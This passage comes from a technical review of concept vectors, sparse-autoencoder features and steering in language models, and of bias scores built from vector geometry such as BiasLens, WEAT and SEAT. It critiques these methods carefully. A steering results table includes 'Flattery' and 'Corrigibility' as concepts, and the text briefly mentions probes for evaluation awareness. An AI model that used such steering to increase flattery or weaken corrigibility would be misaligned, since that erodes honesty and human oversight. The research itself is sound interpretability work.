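where the sum covers only the selected features and dⱼ is the direction of feature j. SDCV thus leaves the noise in the vector and makes it relatively small. If the selected features contribute a part of length 1 and everything else a perpendicular part of length 3, the original vector has a cosine of 0.32 with the selected part. With m = 10, the selected part has a length of 10 and the cosine is 0.96.

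Zhao and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 50 prompts per concept. The table shows by how many percentage points steering increased the share of answers that went in the intended direction.

| Concept | Linear probe | Linear probe with SDCV | Difference in means | Difference in means with SDCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 10 | 22 | 18 | 24 |
| Corrigibility | 6 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 14 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
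| Amazon reviews | 18 | 22 | 38 | 44 |
| Political speech | 12 | 22 | 20 | 36 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 8 | −2 | 2 |

SDCV was better in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 9 percentage points for the linear probe and 7 for the difference in means. But with 50 prompts, each answer counts for 2 points, so even the largest gain, 16 points, comes from eight answers. Zhao and colleagues also tried up to seven values of k and five of m, settings that the ordinary vectors don't have. If they chose the best combination using the same 50 prompts, some of the gain is due to chance.

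Zhao and colleagues also strengthened the features that SDCV had not selected. This usually made steering worse, as expected if the selection matters, but sometimes made no difference. They suggest that an SAE may spread a concept over many features, some of which the selection misses.

SDCV does not protect against confounds. It selects the features that best separate the two groups, so if the honest stories in a contrast set are also calmer, it may well strengthen features for calmness. A researcher could look for such features by reading their labels, but this works only if the labels are accurate.

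### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (2025) compares difference-in-means vectors with SAE features. It takes 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features, has a language model write texts with and without each concept, and tests every method at two layers of two Gemma 2 models. It also tests prompting, which steers by telling the model to include the concept and detects the concept by asking a model whether the text contains it. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings of the concept's presence, the answer's relevance and its fluency in the same way as Scherbakov and colleagues' score.

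| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The SAE features did worst, even though the concepts came from their own labels. Using labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept raised the AUC to 0.917. So for most concepts the SAE had a feature that detected the concept well, but a different feature had that label.

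Difference in means also steered poorly on AxBench. Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors scored about 1.2 on a similar scale, but they were tested with different concepts, prompts and judges, and at the layer and strength that worked best. The AxBench scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging how well any of them can work.

Picking features by how well they detect a concept didn't improve steering. At the two layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, steering with these features scored 0.186 and 0.143, while steering with those with the matching label scored 0.191 and 0.140. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation, distinguishing *input features*, which respond to certain words in the text, from *output features*, which make the model write certain words. One feature at layer 8 was active on the word "primary", but steering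 strongly with it only made the model repeat "school". Steering with a feature for "hair" at layer 22 produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Arad and colleagues measure a feature's effect on the output by strengthening it while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience,". The feature's output score is higher the more this increases the model's probability of writing one of the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most favours. Input features were most common in the first half of the network and output features in the last third, and few features were both. SAE features therefore show the same difference between reading and writing vectors that Gangloff describes for CAVs.

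When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. In AxBench, difference in means scored 0.322 and 0.158 at these layers, and prompting scored about 1.07. This comparison slightly favours the SAE, because the filtered average leaves out the concepts whose features had little effect, while the averages for the other methods include all concepts. The unfiltered features also scored higher than the SAE features in AxBench, so part of the improvement over AxBench came from other differences in the set-up.

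Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels instead. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, through Gemma 2 9B and matched each feature to the tags users had given the posts that activated it. They kept the 50 best matches in each forum. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. They also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels. These did about as badly as in AxBench, so the improvement doesn't come from the test itself.

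Jørgensen and Hansen's selection included a minimum output score, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. This is good evidence that wrong or vague labels caused much of the SAEs' poor performance in AxBench. They tested only concepts for which they had found a good match, so the result isn't evidence that an SAE will have a feature for any given concept. The new labels were also simpler (such as "baseball"), which helped prompting too.

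### Do CAVs contain the matching SAE features?

If a CAV and an SAE feature represent the same concept, that feature should be prominent when the CAV is broken down into SAE features. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested this for 950 concepts from AxBench and a collection of security topics, using four kinds of steering vector at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of the concepts (about four of the 950). This is not significantly better than the 0.12% expected from picking 20 features at random from a dictionary of 16,384.

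The vectors Shukla calculated directly seemed to align with SAE features, but mainly with those for formatting and syntax. The vectors trained to change the output affected behaviour most, yet they were almost perpendicular to the matching features.

The CAVs may be wrong, for example because they separate the two groups of texts by format, as Devbunova's first probe for evaluation awareness did. Or the matching feature may be the wrong one to look for. AxBench takes its concepts from the features' labels, but features with the matching label detected those concepts with an AUC of only 0.695. There is no reason to expect a good CAV to contain a feature that detects its concept poorly.

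The AxBench results partly support the second reading. On the same texts, difference-in-means vectors had an AUC of 0.942, and most of the gap between them and the SAE disappeared when the SAE features were chosen by performance instead of by label. But these texts came from the same kind of generator as the training texts, so a CAV that relied on a confound could have scored just as well.

The SAE itself may also be the problem. A large SAE may split a broad concept into many narrow features, none of which is prominent in the CAV. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a finding that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so the choice of features also depends partly on chance. And Mayne and colleagues found that the encoder's output for a CAV mostly reflects the encoder's constants, so a test that used the encoder would fail even for a perfect CAV.

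A more informative test would first use labelled examples to find the features that best detect the concept, then measure how much of each the CAV contains, including negative amounts. If these features were missing too, the CAV would be the more likely source of the problem.

A CAV and an SAE can match much better than in Shukla's results. *Symbol concept dissociation in SAE steering* examines a direction that controls how neurotic a model's answers are. Of the 32 SAE features that aligned best with this direction, 11 were among those related to the concept. The concept's features had a median rank of 70, compared with 7,695 for features that tracked the number used to specify the level of neuroticism. Vectors rebuilt from only the largest SAE components still steered the model, with an effect per unit of strength of 0.88 for 8 features, 2.08 for 32 and 1.09 for 128. The 128-feature vector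 had a weaker effect per unit of strength than the 32-feature one, even though its cosine with the original direction was 0.81. These results cover only one concept, so they don't show that good matches are common.

### Which directions does the model respond to?

We can also compare CAVs and SAE features without labels, by changing an activation slightly and measuring how the later layers respond. In language models, turning an activation gradually towards a random direction tends to have almost no effect on later layers until the angle is fairly large. We would expect this if the network stores concepts in superposition, because it has to suppress the faint interference between concepts while still responding to the concepts themselves. Such a network should therefore be more sensitive to the directions it uses for concepts than to others.

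In March 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared difference-in-means, SAE and random directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B. They computed the differences in means between English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female, each from 30 matched prompts per side. They then rotated activations at an early layer towards each direction, keeping their length constant, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. The difference-in-means directions had an effect at much smaller angles than the SAE directions, most of which did no better than random ones. This was true even when they chose SAE features that are active on the opposite side, such as features for Mandarin applied to English prompts. They took these results as evidence against the idea that SAEs find the features a model computes with.

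Their later paper is more favourable to SAEs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether a model responds more to a single direction than to a mixture of two. If x₁ and x₂ are the sizes of the change along two perpendicular directions, they assume that the response depends on

w₁|x₁|^p + w₂|x₂|^p

where w₁ and w₂ reflect how sensitive the model is to each direction. If p = 2 and the weights are equal, only the total size of the change matters, and an even mixture has the same effect as either direction alone. If p is greater than 2, a mixture has to be larger to have the same effect, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). The model then treats the two directions as special.

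According to *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, the average exponent in Gemma 2 9B was 2.42 for difference-in-means directions and 2.28 for SAE directions. It was 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for differences between randomly paired texts. By the formula above, an even mixture has to be about 6% larger than a single direction for difference-in-means directions, 4% larger for SAE directions, and less than 1% larger for the two controls. The effects are small, but the random pairs are a strict control because they go through the same calculation as a CAV and lack only a shared concept. The 95% confidence intervals for difference-in-means and SAE directions overlap (2.29–2.62 and 2.14–2.47), so this test doesn't show that CAVs are better than SAE features.

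The two results are compatible because the exponent does not measure how sensitive the model is to each direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first rescale every direction by the angle at which it starts to have an effect, so a model can need a large perturbation along an SAE direction and still respond to it more than to a mixture.

The evidence for CAVs is broader. Exponents above 2 appeared in six models, while the SAE figure comes from the 33 most active features at one early layer of one model. Another SAE might give a different result. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that features from sparser SAEs had more influence on the model's output, but Jørgensen and Hansen saw little effect of sparsity on steering.

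A high exponent doesn't prove that a direction is a feature either. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest exponents, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

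## How is the similarity of concept directions used to measure association?

Some researchers use the angle between directions to measure bias, such as a model's tendency to associate doctors with men. The more common approach is to write test sentences and compare the model's outputs. Comparing directions takes less work but is useful only if the angles reflect how the model treats the concepts.

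### Association tests on words and sentences

The idea comes from word embeddings. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned a psychological test of people's associations into the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word w and two sets of attribute words, A and B, they compute

s(w) = (average cosine of w with A) − (average cosine of w with B)

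WEAT takes the average of s for each of two groups of target words, such as flowers and insects, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of s over all the target words. With pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes, the result for flowers and insects was 1.50. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with a result of 1.81. A related score for occupations correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in 50 American occupations, so cosines between word embeddings can reflect a real pattern in society. However, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

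May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, extended the test to networks that turn a whole sentence into one vector. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into a sentence that adds little meaning, such as "This is Katie", and applies the same formula to the sentence vectors. The results were less consistent. For BERT, the association of men with maths and women with art had a p-value of 0.00001, but replacing maths with science raised it to 0.14, even though the two tests should give similar results. May and colleagues suggest that cosine similarity may not measure similarity well in such networks. They also warn that SEAT can show that a bias is present but not that it is absent.

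### How BiasLens works

*Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compares CAVs instead of words or sentences. Its method, BiasLens, measures whether a target concept, such as "doctor", is closer to one reference concept, such as "male", than to another, such as "female".

Gao and colleagues use GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to write 150 short sentences for each concept. They vary the tone, format and setting in the prompts, and instruct GPT-4o to avoid stereotypes, because if it described most doctors as men, the CAV for "doctor" would lean towards "male" whatever the tested model had learned. The negative examples are 150 short passages of web text. At each layer, they use logistic regression on the activations at the last token to learn a CAV of length 1.

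They then give the model a single prompt, such as "I am diagnosing a patient as a doctor. The patient is", and steer it towards the concept. At each layer, they add the CAV repeatedly until that layer's classifier gives the concept a probability of at least 99.9%, then pass the activation on to the next layer.

How far this moves the activation depends on the classifier, so the distance can differ greatly between concepts. A probability of 99.9% requires w · h + b to be about 6.9, and each addition of the CAV raises this sum by the length of w. In the toy classifier from earlier, w has length 3, so a sum that starts at −3 needs four additions. If w had length 0.5, it would need 20.

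An SAE encoder converts the final layer's activation into a list of feature activities, once without steering and once with it. Gao and colleagues normalise both lists and subtract:

C = Norm(z_steered) − Norm(z_original)

BiasLens uses this difference to represent the concept. It encodes whole activations rather than the CAV alone, which avoids much of the problem that Mayne and colleagues found with encoder constants.

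Gao and colleagues illustrate this step with the concept "food" in Gemma 2 2B, using a prompt about a visit to a theatre. None of the active features had a food-related label without steering, compared with 14.7% with steering. Subtracting the unsteered list moved the food features much higher in the ranking. The test covers only one concept and relies on automatic feature labels, which are often inaccurate.

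In another example, steering towards "music" activated music features, but the model's text still did not mention music. Gao and colleagues see this as a strength, because BiasLens can detect a concept that does not appear in the output. It also means BiasLens could report an association between concepts that has no effect on what the model writes.

The bias score is the difference between two cosines, without its sign:

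bias = |cos(C_target, C_ref1) − cos(C_target, C_ref2)|

Suppose "doctor" has a cosine of 0.62 with "male" and 0.50 with "female". Its score is the absolute difference, 0.12. If "nurse" has a cosine of 0.50 with "male" and 0.62 with "female", its score is also 0.12. A concept with cosines of 0.12 and 0 gets the same score, though it is hardly related to either reference.

### Results in medicine and education

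Gao and colleagues applied BiasLens to five medical and five educational concepts. In Gemma 2 2B, "illness" scored 0.1008 with "male" and "female" as references, the highest score among the five contrasts they tried for that concept. The table compares some of the scores across their three models.

| Target and references | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness: male or female | 0.1008 | 0.0733 | 0.0039 |
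| Mental illness: rich or poor | 0.0862 | 0.2377 | 0.0273 |
| Mental illness: white or black | 0.0321 | 0.1618 | 0.0000 |
| Surgery: public or private insurance | 0.1134 | 0.0033 | 0.0039 |
| Science: native or second-language speaker | 0.2933 | 0.0900 | 0.0391 |

The scores vary widely between models. The association between insurance and surgery is one of the strongest medical results in the smaller Gemma model and almost absent in the larger one. The models may really differ, or the scores may be noisy. Gao and colleagues give no error bars and use one prompt per setting. They acknowledge that other prompts could give different results and suggest averaging over several.

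All medical scores for Llama are multiples of about 0.0039, or 1/256, probably because of rounding in low-precision arithmetic. So a score of 0.0039 is one rounding step from zero.

BiasLens also has no significance test like WEAT's, which checks how often randomly regrouping the target words gives an equally large difference. A similar check for BiasLens could measure how often many pairs of unrelated references score above 0.1. Without such a check, it is hard to say whether 0.1008 is large. In the same model, 40 occupations scored between 0.15 and 0.33 for gender, though with a different prompt.

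Gao and colleagues claim more from the medical results than the method supports. They write that the model aligns "insured patients" more with surgery, but their two references were public and private insurance, and patients with either are insured. They also write in the abstract that insurance status can cause the model to give biased diagnostic assessments, but they did not compare any diagnoses. The score of 0.1134 means only that "surgery" was closer to one kind of insurance than to the other.

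### Cost and reach

BiasLens is attractive because it needs no test set. Gao and colleagues mention a bias dataset of 12,000 examples that took four people to label. With BiasLens, an analyst names three concepts, GPT-4o writes 450 sentences in under eight minutes, and training the classifiers takes less than a minute. Gao and colleagues estimate that the whole process is about 50 times faster than building and running a manual test.

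BiasLens saves the most effort on subjects that have no benchmark yet, such as links between a patient's income and particular illnesses. It saves less where a benchmark exists, because researchers can reuse the labelled test set for every new model. BiasLens requires access to the model's activations and an SAE for its last layer, which rules out most commercial models.

Given these advantages, even a rough measure would help researchers decide what to test more carefully. But BiasLens can help in this way only if the associations it scores highly tend to be ones that affect the model's behaviour.

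### Agreement with measures of behaviour

The abstract reports strong agreement with traditional bias measures, with Spearman correlations above 0.85. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

To compare BiasLens with the model's behaviour, Gao and colleagues ranked six target concepts by BiasLens score and by four measures of how the model handles sentiment. The targets were food, service and price in restaurant reviews, and acting, music and comedy in film reviews, and the references were "positive" and "negative". The F1 difference compares how accurately the model classifies positive and negative reviews that mention the concept. Equal opportunity compares how often it correctly classifies positive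 reviews in two groups, while individual and group fairness measure shifts in the sentiment of its outputs. Using occupations as targets, they also compared BiasLens with SEAT and with a perplexity test, which measures how well the model predicts the same text after a male or a female prompt.

| Measure compared with BiasLens | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 difference | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
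| Equal opportunity | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Individual fairness | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Group fairness | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| SEAT | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Perplexity | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Only four of the 18 correlations are above 0.85. In Llama, BiasLens ranks the six concepts in the same order as group fairness and in almost exactly the reverse order of equal opportunity.

A correlation over six items is coarse. The formula becomes 1 − Σd²/35, so swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. Swapping the first and last items lowers it to −0.43, even though the other four stay in place. With six items, a correlation has to reach 0.83 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Of the 12 correlations with measures of behaviour, four reach this threshold, and another is equally strong but in the wrong direction.

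Some ranks also depend on tiny gaps. In Llama, the F1 differences for comedy and music were 0.0025 and 0.0027, too close to tell which is larger with 2,000 reviews per concept.

The six concepts are not really independent cases either. In Gemma 2 9B, BiasLens and all four behavioural measures score every film concept higher than every restaurant concept. In Llama, BiasLens, the F1 difference and group fairness score the restaurant concepts higher, while equal opportunity and individual fairness score the film concepts higher. Two rankings of six items have a correlation of at least 0.54 if they share the same top three, and at most −0.54 if the top three in one are the bottom three in the other. The split between film and restaurant concepts therefore determines the sign of every correlation between BiasLens and a behavioural measure in these two models.

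The film and restaurant concepts differ in more than meaning, because the reviews come from different websites and Gao and colleagues used different steering prompts for the two groups. The correlations in the larger models may therefore mostly reflect one difference between two datasets.

This doesn't explain the correlation of 0.94 with the F1 difference in Gemma 2 2B, where the two groups overlap. A random ordering would produce a correlation that high less than 1% of the time, so this is the best evidence for BiasLens in the comparison. But it is one of 12 correlations, and the other three for the same model are between 0.14 and 0.43.

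The behavioural measures are also inconsistent with one another. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between the F1 difference and equal opportunity is −0.03. In Llama, the correlation between group fairness and equal opportunity is −0.94, so no ranking could match both. Gao and colleagues argue that BiasLens balances the measures, but with only six concepts, we can't tell whether it does or whether its ranking just happens to resemble that of one measure.

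Larger tests of behaviour have the same problem. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) ran ten bias tests on ten leading models. Eight detected occupational gender bias, but they agreed no better than chance on which models were more biased. Noise in the individual tests explains part of this. Guey and colleagues think the tests also measure different things, because agreement did not improve among six weaker models that differed more in ability. Although their study ranks models, and Gao and colleagues rank concepts within a model, it shows why agreement with one behavioural test is weak evidence that a score measures bias in general.

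### The comparison with SEAT

The comparison with SEAT has more items but a different flaw, because its significance filter excludes occupations with strong female associations. Gao and colleagues computed SEAT effects for 40 occupations and kept only those with a p-value of at most 0.05. The test is one-sided, so a strong female association gives a p-value near 1. In Gemma 2 2B, "receptionist" and "housekeeper" had the two largest effects in absolute value, −1.19 and −1.10, and both were dropped. The 15 remaining occupations all leaned male, and their largest effect was 0.60, for "sheriff".

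The correlation of 0.79 comes from these 15 occupations. BiasLens ignores the direction of a bias, so it is natural to compare its scores with the size of the SEAT effect in either direction. Over all 40 occupations, the correlation between the two is about −0.18, using the scores that Gao and colleagues publish. "Receptionist" and "housekeeper" rank only 21st and 28th by BiasLens score.

In Llama, 19 occupations passed the filter, and their BiasLens scores took only two values, 0 and 0.0039. The correlation of 0.42 therefore depends on a difference of one rounding step.

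The lowest of the 40 Gemma scores is also oddly high, at 0.149 in the smaller model and 0.098 in the larger one. If some occupations leaned male and others female, we would expect at least a few scores near zero. The likely explanation is that one of the two gender vectors is closer to occupations in general, perhaps because of how GPT-4o wrote the sentences for it.

Suppose "male" is 0.25 closer than "female" to a typical occupation. An occupation that leans male by 0.05 relative to the others then scores 0.30, and one that leans female by 0.05 scores 0.20. An occupation that leans female by 0.25 scores zero and appears the least biased. The score would then rank occupations from most female to most male instead of from least to most biased. The data partly fit this, since the correlation between SEAT effects and BiasLens over all 40 occupations in the smaller Gemma rises to about 0.41 if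 we keep the sign of the SEAT effects.

WEAT and SEAT largely avoid this problem because they compare two sets of targets as well as two sets of attributes. If every word is closer to "pleasant" than to "unpleasant", the difference affects flowers and insects alike and cancels out. BiasLens has only one target, so the difference remains. A simple remedy would be to compute the difference between the two cosines for many targets, then subtract the average from each difference before judging its size.

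### Direction and shared text

Taking the absolute value also hides which group the model favours. An auditor who finds a score of 0.2 for "surgeon" needs to know whether the model associates the word more with men or with women, which the two cosines already show. The favoured group can also vary with the task. In Guey and colleagues' tests, models that had to choose between equal candidates mostly favoured women, but their free writing followed male stereotypes.

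Other methods keep the sign. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) extracts a single vector for gender and uses it to measure and change how a model represents gender. A projection onto such a vector is positive for one gender and negative for the other.

BiasLens's contrast sets are another source of error. All the positive examples are short sentences by GPT-4o and all the negatives are web text, so every CAV may partly detect GPT-4o's style. This would make all the concepts look more similar than they are. Subtracting one cosine from the other removes part of the effect, because the shared style raises both.

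It does not remove a property that the target's sentences share with those of only one reference. For example, GPT-4o's sentences about illness and poverty may be gloomier than its sentences about wealth. "Illness" would then be closer to "poor" than to "rich" even if the tested model had no particular association between illness and income.

Gao and colleagues argue that BiasLens is robust to the choice of examples because its classifiers averaged over 99% accuracy. But a classifier could reach that accuracy by distinguishing GPT-4o's sentences from web text. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) warns that concept scores can encode attributes such as gender while passing accuracy checks. Scherbakov and colleagues' comparison of two story-writing models also showed that high accuracy doesn't imply a stable direction.

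Gao and colleagues also point out that the later steps use only activations and CAVs, not the example sentences. But the CAVs are learned from those sentences, so a different set could change the score. A direct test would be to have another language model write the sentences, or to use generated negatives, and compare the scores.

No revised version of BiasLens and no independent replication appear to have come out since the preprint of May 2025.

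### Evidence from other internal measures

Researchers have long disagreed about whether bias measured inside a model predicts bias in its behaviour. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues review the evidence in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) and call it inconclusive. One large comparison found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages, but the strongest negative results came from word embeddings rather than language model activations.

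The choice of test text may explain some of the disagreement. According to *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), linear probes for bias reach an AUC of 1.0 on artificial texts that differ only in a marker such as gender, but 0.55–0.75 on realistic text. Internal tests mostly use artificial text, so they may make the associations look clearer than they are in ordinary use.

Jeliński and colleagues used sentence vectors instead of CAVs, but they tested their internal measure more thoroughly than Gao and colleagues tested theirs. They asked whether fine-tuning changes a model's associations with social groups. They trained versions of three models on harmful data and on harmless data, then merged these versions in different proportions. For each training method, this produced seven versions of each model, ranging from safe to harmful.

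To compare versions, they described each sentence by its cosines with 1,000 fixed sentences instead of by its raw activation. They then measured whether sentences about a group were closer to positive or to negative statements about people, and subtracted the original model's value:

ΔB = B(fine-tuned model) − B(original model)

A negative value means the group moved towards the negative statements. ΔB tracked the change in biased output in 15 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and training method, with correlations of up to 0.84 in absolute value. It detected versions that had become more biased with an AUC of 0.65–0.99. The relationship also held for 21 versions the researchers trained separately.

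Unlike the BiasLens score, ΔB keeps the direction of the association. Comparing each model with its original also cancels any constant tendency for one set of statements to be closer. But the versions range from safe to harmful by design, and more harmful training data probably both shifts the activations and worsens the output. That could produce much of the correlation even if ΔB revealed little about any particular group. The results therefore support using geometry to detect a large change in a model more than they support using it to rank the associations within one.

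## What else changes the cosine between two concept directions?

BiasLens and similar methods use a higher cosine as a sign of closer association. Confounds, including concepts that occur together in the examples, can raise the cosine without a closer association. Even when the contrast sets have no such confounds, the cosine also depends on choices and chance that have little to do with either concept.

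### A shared baseline

Suppose researchers want vectors for "surgeon" and "violin". For each concept, they average the activations of sentences that a language model wrote about it, then subtract the average for random web text. Both sets of sentences differ from web text in the same way, because the same model wrote them. If this shared difference has length 2, and each concept adds a part of length 1 that is perpendicular to everything else, the vectors are

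surgeon: (2, 1, 0)

violin: (2, 0, 1)

The two concept directions have a dot product of 4 and each has a squared length of 5, so their cosine is 0.8, although the concepts have nothing in common.

Raw activations have an even larger part in common. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports the average activation for each token in the vocabulary. In the last layer of GPT-2, the mean of these averages has a length of 379, and a typical token's average differs from the mean by about 0.3 times that length. If these differences are perpendicular to the mean and to each other, two such averages have a cosine of 1/(1 + 0.3²), or 0.92. In the early and middle layers, where the ratio is about 0.8, the same calculation gives 0.61.

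Taking the difference in means between a concept and its opposite avoids this problem because any constant offset cancels, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* points out. But when many concepts share one baseline, their vectors again have a component in common. Gangloff compared five ways of constructing vectors for 136 mathematical concepts in four models. With a single baseline, the average cosine between two concepts was 0.68–0.84. One baseline was a collection of texts on history, biology, cooking, law and music, so every vector built with it also contained the general difference between mathematical and other writing. These vectors had an average cosine of 0.71–0.74 with that difference. The shared component alone would give two otherwise perpendicular vectors a cosine of about 0.50–0.55 (0.71² to 0.74²).

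The usual remedy is *centring*, which means subtracting the average over all the concepts in the set:

vᵢ = μᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ μⱼ

Centring removes whatever all the concepts share. In Gangloff's comparison, it reduced the average cosine to 0.00, and the centred vectors were the best at separating a structure's parents in the mathematical hierarchy from unrelated structures. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 0.362 to 0.002, for the centres of activation clusters in a small model, Pythia-160m.

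But centring also makes the cosine depend on how many concepts are averaged. Subtracting the average of the two toy vectors, (2, 0.5, 0.5), leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1, so "surgeon" and "violin" now look like perfect opposites. If n concept vectors have equal length and are perpendicular apart from the shared part, centring gives each pair a cosine of −1/(n − 1). That is −0.5 for three concepts, −0.1 for eleven and −0.007 for Gangloff's 136.

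The average cosine after centring therefore carries almost no information. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if n centred vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine is exactly −1/(n − 1), whatever the network has learned. The paper adds that this result invalidates some of the evidence in an earlier report by the same researchers. Gangloff's 0.00 also follows from the arithmetic, and only the differences between pairs can be informative.

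The cosine between two centred concept directions still depends on the other concepts in the set. Suppose every medical concept has a "medicine" part of length 1 and a part of its own, also of length 1, that is perpendicular to the medicine part and to the other concepts' own parts. In a large set with few medical concepts, two of them have a cosine of about 0.5 after centring. In a large set with only medical concepts, centring removes the medicine part, and their cosine is about zero. Both values are correct, but the first measures similarity relative to concepts in general and the second measures similarity relative to other medical concepts.

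### Choosing an inner product

The angle between two vectors depends on the *inner product*, the rule for multiplying them. The usual rule is the dot product, but Park and colleagues argue that a model's output probabilities give no reason to prefer it.

The probability of token y after text x is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the token's vector. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace every token vector γ by Aγ and every final activation λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. All the dot products stay the same, and so do all the probabilities. Take

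A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which gives A⁻ᵀ = [[1, 0], [−1, 1]]

A change of coordinates can turn the activation (2, 3) into (2, 1) and the token vector (1, 4) into (5, 4). Their dot product is 14 both before and after, but the angles between directions change. Among token vectors, the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. Among activations, the same two directions become (1, −1) and (0, 1), with a cosine of −0.71. The model can therefore produce the same outputs whether two concepts look unrelated, similar or opposed.

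Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product by a principle: concepts that can vary freely of each other should be perpendicular. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two such concepts are uncorrelated. This leaves a whole family of possible inner products. They use the simplest one and call it the *causal inner product*:

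⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary. If it is the identity matrix before the change in the example, it becomes [[2, 1], [1, 1]], whose inverse is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. With this inverse, the product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 0, so the two directions are perpendicular again.

For directions in the final activations, the corresponding rule is aᵀ Cov(γ) b, without the inverse. Adding the vector a to the final activation changes the score of token y by a · γ(y), so the cosine under this rule is the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the two vectors' effects on token scores. Two vectors are similar in this sense if they make the same tokens more likely.

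Park and colleagues compared the ordinary and causal inner products on 27 concepts, such as male or female and singular or plural. In Llama 2 7B, the ordinary inner product worked surprisingly well, although it made the contrast between common and rare words look related to many concepts that can vary independently of it. In Gemma 2B, it did not reflect meaning, while the causal inner product still did. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* suggests that the ordinary inner product often works because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular, but the Gemma result shows that we can't rely on this.

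Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that the definitions behind the causal inner product rely on pairs of single tokens, and that no such pair captures truthfulness. They instead apply the covariance of the token vectors to differences between the activations of whole prompts. This makes the method more widely applicable, but Park and colleagues' argument does not cover activations inside the network.

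### What normalisation changes

We can choose any A only at the output, where the model multiplies the final activation by the token vectors. Most CAVs come from middle layers, where many models apply RMSNorm before each attention or feed-forward step, dividing the activation by the root mean square of its numbers. According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a general invertible matrix then changes the output, because it scales the lengths of different activations by different factors. For example, the matrix A above leaves (1, 0) at length 1 but stretches (0, 1) to length 1.41. Rotations and reflections preserve every length, so later weights can still compensate for them, but they don't change any cosines.

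RMSNorm usually also multiplies each number by a learned factor. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that, with these factors in place, the only rotations and reflections still allowed are generally those that reorder the numbers or flip their signs. If we absorb the factors into the next layer's weights, all rotations are possible. Rotations, reorderings and sign flips leave the cosines in the residual stream unchanged. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the numbers, which gives one direction a special role. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite a LayerNorm model with RMSNorm, but this can change cosines because it removes each vector's average. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) become (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), and their cosine goes from 0 to −0.5.

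The objection from Park and colleagues is therefore much weaker in the residual stream than at the output. The trained network determines the cosine in the residual stream, except for the effect of the average that LayerNorm ignores. But the cosine still doesn't necessarily measure meaning, because it treats all directions alike, while later layers may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another.

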